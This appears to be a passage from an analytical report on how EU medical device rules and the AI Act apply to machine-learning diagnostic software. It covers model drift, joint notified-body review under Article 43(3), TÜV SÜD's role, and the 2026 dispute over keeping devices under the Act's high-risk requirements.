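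The safety argument against learning in the field is stronger than the critics acknowledge. Hospitals produce plenty of data, but the labels may be poor. If radiologists trust the software too much, they will repeat its mistakes in their reports, and the software will then train on those reports. The copies in different hospitals would also come to differ, so a fault in one might not exist in another. Investigators could reproduce a wrong result only if the device had saved the exact state of its model at the time.

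These dangers are much smaller when a company retrains a locked model and tests it before release. If the company has already agreed on the data, tests and tolerances with its notified body, a second full review probably adds little safety. Change plans would be most useful for this kind of update.

### Locked models and drift

A locked model's performance can fall even though the model itself has not changed. The X-ray software in the previous section did worse on scanner B than on scanner A, but it found 92 per cent of diseased cases overall because most of them came from scanner A. If hospitals replace their equipment until four fifths of the cases come from scanner B, the overall figure drops to 83 per cent.

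Data drift is a change in the inputs, while concept drift is a change in the correct answer for a given input, for instance because doctors adopt a new definition of a disease. With concept drift, X-rays can look the same as before, so checking the images alone would miss the problem.

Rad named market surveillance as one of the notified body's testing criteria in the Plattform Lernende Systeme interview, and the questionnaire has eleven questions on it. Reviewers ask which thresholds will lead the manufacturer to act, in particular to reassess whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. They ask how the manufacturer will check whether field data still match the training data, and which kinds of drift it expects. They also ask how, and how often, it will check that the reference diagnosis is still current. They don't ask how often it will compare field data with the training data, although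 the effect of a new scanner would probably show up first in that comparison. IMDRF's draft treats monitoring and evaluating real-world performance as separate steps in a device's life cycle.

Monitoring is hard because the company has to learn about patients whose disease the software missed, which may come to light months later or never. But the type of scanner and the share of flagged images are available the same day. Prinz and colleagues suggest control charts, which plot such a value over time and show when it leaves its normal range. If the share of flagged X-rays fell from 12 to 8 per cent within a month, the cause could be drift or just fewer sick patients in summer. Somebody would have to check a sample of the images to find out.

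If the problem is drift, the company can warn hospitals, exclude the new scanner from the intended purpose or retrain the model. A retrained model may need the notified body's approval again. Until the new version arrives, hospitals must either do without the software or use it knowing that it misses more than it used to.

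## How medical device work shapes TÜV SÜD's approach to the AI Act

The MDR deals with labelling, retraining and drift only through general rules on safety and performance. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, addresses several of these directly. Its main requirements for medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028, unless the EU first exempts devices from them, as the European Commission has proposed.

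### When a device counts as high-risk

The AI Act reserves most of its requirements for "high-risk" systems. According to MDCG's *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025), an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and the device needs an assessment by a notified body.

The chest X-ray software is in class IIb, so it is high-risk. A class I app that calculates fertile days isn't high-risk, even if it uses machine learning. Neither is software that a hospital develops for its own use under the MDR's exemption, because no notified body assesses it. Such software can miss a tumour as easily as a purchased product can. The MDCG promises further guidance on it.

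The AI Act's "high-risk" label is a poor guide to how dangerous a device is. Class IIa software is high-risk under the AI Act even though it ranks as low to medium risk under the MDR, and the label doesn't move it to a higher MDR class. The MDR class determines the label, so if the reform of Rule 11 moved some software down to class I, that software would normally not be subject to the AI Act's high-risk requirements either.

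A 2026 amendment also narrows the definition of "safety component". According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as high-risk merely because it is built into a regulated device, unless its failure would endanger health. The change doesn't help the X-ray company, because its software is itself the device.

### One review under two laws

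Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, the manufacturer follows the MDR procedure for the device's class, and the notified body checks the device against the AI Act's technical requirements as part of that procedure. The X-ray company would submit a single technical file for both laws. It could also add the AI Act's rules on quality management to its existing ISO 13485 quality system.

MDCG confirms that the MDR's sampling rules also apply under the AI Act. Reviewers sample class IIa devices by category, so a company with five high-risk AI products in the same category could start selling all five after a review of only one file.

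Article 43(3) also gives notified bodies powers from the AI Act's own assessment procedure, and these may change device reviews more than the new paperwork does. Where necessary, a notified body can demand full access to the training, validation and test data. It can run its own tests if the manufacturer's don't convince it, and as a last resort it can ask for the trained model and its parameters. If the training data fail the requirements, the manufacturer has to retrain the model before applying again.

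Team-NB's position paper *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (9 April 2025) adds source code to this list. But it cites Article 74(13), which gives market surveillance authorities the power to access source code.

Team-NB stresses that notified bodies will still concentrate on quality management and technical documentation, and that the Act doesn't require extra testing by default. If notified bodies did run their own tests, they would depend less on the manufacturer's results.

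Notified bodies would also need suitable test data. A public collection of chest X-rays, for example, is little use if the manufacturer has already trained its model on it. Team-NB sees no easy way for them to obtain independent test data, and expects only partial help from the European Health Data Space, a planned EU system for sharing health data. Most of its rules on reusing data start to apply in March 2029, so it will probably come too late even for the postponed date of August 2028. Inspecting the manufacturer's own data is also difficult, because both sides need secure access and an agreement that satisfies data protection law.

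### Who may carry out the review

Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a notified body designated under the MDR may check the Act's requirements only if the authorities have also assessed it against four of the Act's provisions. The body must be independent of the AI system's provider and must not have helped design the system or advised on it. It must also be competent in the field and have enough permanently available staff who know about the relevant types of AI, about data and about the Act's requirements.

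The two provisions on independence resemble the MDR's rules, so an established notified body should meet them easily. To meet the other two, it would have to show that its reviewers understand machine learning and the AI Act.

Team-NB favoured authorising notified bodies under the AI Act by extending the software codes in their existing MDR designations. It expected the alternative, a full designation under the AI Act, to take considerable time. It reported with concern that some discussions among the authorities pointed towards ruling out the shorter route, which it thought would contradict Article 43(3). Both routes also depend on national laws, and some member states were behind with theirs. Team-NB predicted a shortage of authorised bodies and a backlog of devices. Its members had an interest in a quick procedure, but a shortage did follow the introduction of the MDR.

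As of December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether TÜV SÜD Product Service has this additional authority. Its MDR designation isn't evidence either way, because it dates from 2019, five years before the AI Act. TÜV SÜD says it accepts AI devices, but any notified body with the right MDR codes may assess such devices today, with or without this authority.

TÜV SÜD doesn't need the authority now because the high-risk requirements don't apply yet. It will need the authority well before August 2028, because a manufacturer that wants to launch a new device that month must have finished its assessment by then.

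Devices already in use at that point come under the high-risk requirements only once their design changes significantly, by the logic of the MDCG guidance (which still gives the old date of August 2027). The X-ray company might therefore rush to release a retrained model in July 2028, or delay a useful update after that.

### What overlaps and what is new

A manufacturer that has worked through the notified bodies' questionnaire will recognise much of the AI Act. The table compares the Act's main technical requirements with current medical device reviews.

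| Duty | What device reviewers already examine | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance | Source, amount, labels and representativeness of the data | Binding rules for training data and a search for discriminatory bias |
| Logging | Identification of the product, version control, monitoring after sale | Automatic records of events while the system operates |
| Human oversight | Usability, blind trust in results, alarms and other risk controls | An explicit duty to let people supervise the system and intervene |
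| Accuracy and robustness | Performance targets, test results, cybersecurity | Protection against attacks specific to AI, accuracy figures in the instructions |

The MDR concentrates on the clinical data that show how a finished device performs. Article 10 of the AI Act also covers the data used to build the model, which must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Reviewers already ask about this, but most of their questions about labelling lack a legal basis. Article 10 provides one by expressly mentioning labelling.

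Manufacturers must also look for biases that could harm health or lead to unlawful discrimination. The X-ray company would need to know patients' ethnic origin to check whether its software misses more disease in one ethnic group than in others. Data protection law treats ethnic origin as especially sensitive, but the AI Act allows companies to use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias.

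Logging is the clearest addition the AI Act makes to the MDR. The MDR's unique identifier helps to trace a device through the supply chain, for instance to the hospitals that bought it, while Article 12 of the AI Act requires the system itself to record events as it runs. Suppose a radiologist finds a tumour in September and sees that it was already visible on an X-ray from March. A good log would show which version of the model processed the March image and whether it flagged the tumour. Without the log, it might be impossible to tell whether the software missed the tumour or a doctor overlooked the warning. The Act doesn't list exactly which events a diagnostic system must record, so manufacturers will have to propose a selection and reviewers judge it.

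Human oversight partly overlaps with the MDR's approach to risk. Manufacturers must first make the design safe, then add protection such as alarms, and finally warn users about the risks that remain. MDCG accepts oversight as one of these risk controls but warns against letting people intervene at any moment. For example, a surgeon who halts a highly autonomous surgical robot in the middle of a critical step might endanger the patient.

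The overlap is greatest for accuracy. Like the questionnaire, the AI Act requires tests against measures and thresholds that the manufacturer has set in advance, and it prescribes no minimum sensitivity. Manufacturers must state accuracy in the instructions for use, which should at least give hospitals some figures to compare.

Other additions apply after sale. Hospitals must monitor the systems they use and, where relevant, inform the manufacturer. This could reveal some missed diagnoses that the manufacturer would otherwise never hear about. Where relevant, manufacturers must also monitor how their product interacts with other AI. For example, another company's program might draft radiology reports based on the X-ray software's flags and repeat any mistakes in them.

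Device reviewers will probably have the least experience with fundamental rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination and human dignity. Team-NB says manufacturers will have to include these rights in their risk assessments, and asks for guidance on how to do so. A reviewer can judge a missed tumour by its medical consequences, but there is no comparable measure for a violation of a patient's dignity.

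### What TÜV SÜD can carry over

The questionnaire is the best-documented link between TÜV SÜD's device work and the AI Act, since two of the company's employees helped write both the questionnaire and the 2019 guideline that preceded it. Judging by the comparison above, the promised revision for the AI Act will need more on logging and fundamental rights, while many questions on data could stay the same, with a legal reference added.

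The life-cycle method also fits the AI Act, which requires risk management throughout a system's life. The 2019 guideline covered everything from the developers' skills to monitoring after sale. Medical device makers were managing risks this way long before either text existed, so the similarity doesn't prove that TÜV SÜD influenced the Act. The single combined review isn't specific to TÜV SÜD either, because Article 43(3) requires it of every notified body.

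It would make sense for TÜV SÜD to give the AI Act checks to the people who already examine machine-learning models, but this is an inference. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, points out that notified bodies have assessed AI in medical devices for years, and it expects mainly administrative and legal difficulties. However, it is not public how many of these reviewers TÜV SÜD has, and Team-NB's confidence in its members does not show that TÜV SÜD has enough.

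TÜV SÜD could use parts of this approach for AI in other products, such as lifts or toys. Questions about labels, data splits and version control apply to almost any trained model. But clinical evaluation has no direct equivalent for those products, and a reviewer who understands how a missed tumour can harm a patient may know little about lifts.

### The dispute over whether devices stay in

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. The Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk AI in products under Section A, which includes the MDR and the IVDR. Section B contains laws on cars, aircraft and some other products. The high-risk requirements don't apply directly to AI in these products, but the EU has to take them into account when it writes rules for those sectors.

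In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving both device regulations to Section B as part of its MDR reform. AI devices would remain within the AI Act's scope but would no longer have to meet its high-risk requirements, according to *AI in Medicine*, an analysis from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center. The Commission could add specific rules for these devices later.

A separate amendment to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus, was already under negotiation. The Commission had proposed only a delay for devices in that amendment, but the European Parliament also wanted to use it to move them to Section B. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected in March that AI devices would keep the label "high-risk" without any meaningful duties. The campaign group didn't think copying the requirements into the MDR would solve this. In the same month CPME (2026), which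 represents European doctors, asked the EU to keep the current rules and develop further guidance, arguing that the AI Act already lets manufacturers combine their paperwork.

The governments of the member states also wanted both sets of rules to apply in parallel, and MedTech Europe, the device industry's European association, acknowledged that their position prevailed. The agreement of 7 May 2026 kept medical devices in Section A. According to Taylor Wessing, the negotiators postponed the high-risk requirements for devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. They also agreed that the Commission could limit particular AI Act requirements where the MDR already imposes equivalent ones. Until it does, manufacturers must prepare to meet both sets of rules.

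The European Parliament approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and it has been in force since July 2026. But the amendment left the Commission's MDR reform pending, and in September the TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* warned that the reform could still take medical devices out of the AI Act while attention was elsewhere.

The Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the reform on 3 December 2026. *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, published by RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists, reports that the committee kept most of the Commission's proposal but made certain changes. On the same day, the TÜV-Verband criticised exemptions from the AI Act as a possible new risk to patients. Together, the report and the criticism suggest that the committee kept the move to Section B, but they don't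 confirm it. Even if it did, it may have written some AI requirements into the MDR, so the effect on AI devices is still unconfirmed. The Parliament and the governments must still agree on a final text, and the governments insisted on parallel rules only seven months ago.

### Double regulation and who pays for it

Manufacturers object to what they call double regulation. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of a company whose software helps pathologists detect cancer. The MDR already requires the company to show that its product is clinically valid and to monitor it after sale. The association argues that a separate procedure for the AI would repeat this work without making patients safer. BVMed, its German counterpart, also supports the move to Section B.

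Article 43(3) of the AI Act was written to avoid sending such a company through a separate procedure, which weakens this argument. The company would have one review and one technical file. Some of the new requirements, such as automatic logs, also don't repeat anything in the MDR.

The industry has a better case on the details. Manufacturers may have to report incidents in two systems, and they have to check software changes against two definitions. Harmonised standards for the AI Act are also late. Team-NB notes that without them, notified bodies must compare each device with the state of the art, which takes more work. The extra work is hardest on small companies, which make up around 90 per cent of the industry according to the European Commission. But the EU could reduce much of it through standards, shared databases and the Commission's new power to remove duplicate requirements, without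 moving devices to Section B.

If devices do move and the Commission does not then add rules on training data to the MDR, reviewers would have to keep relying on a non-binding questionnaire. They might also lose the express right to inspect the data.

The TÜV companies sell mandatory checks and can bill more hours for each additional requirement. If the requirements disappeared, manufacturers would save those fees and the wages of the staff who prepare the files. The TÜV companies' loss would be limited, because most AI devices would still need a notified body under the MDR. The doctors' group CPME and the campaign group Health Action International also want devices to stay under the AI Act's requirements, and neither sells certificates. Their support makes the TÜV-Verband's warning harder to dismiss as self-interested, but it doesn't show how many faults the additional checks would find,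 which nobody can count until the checks begin.
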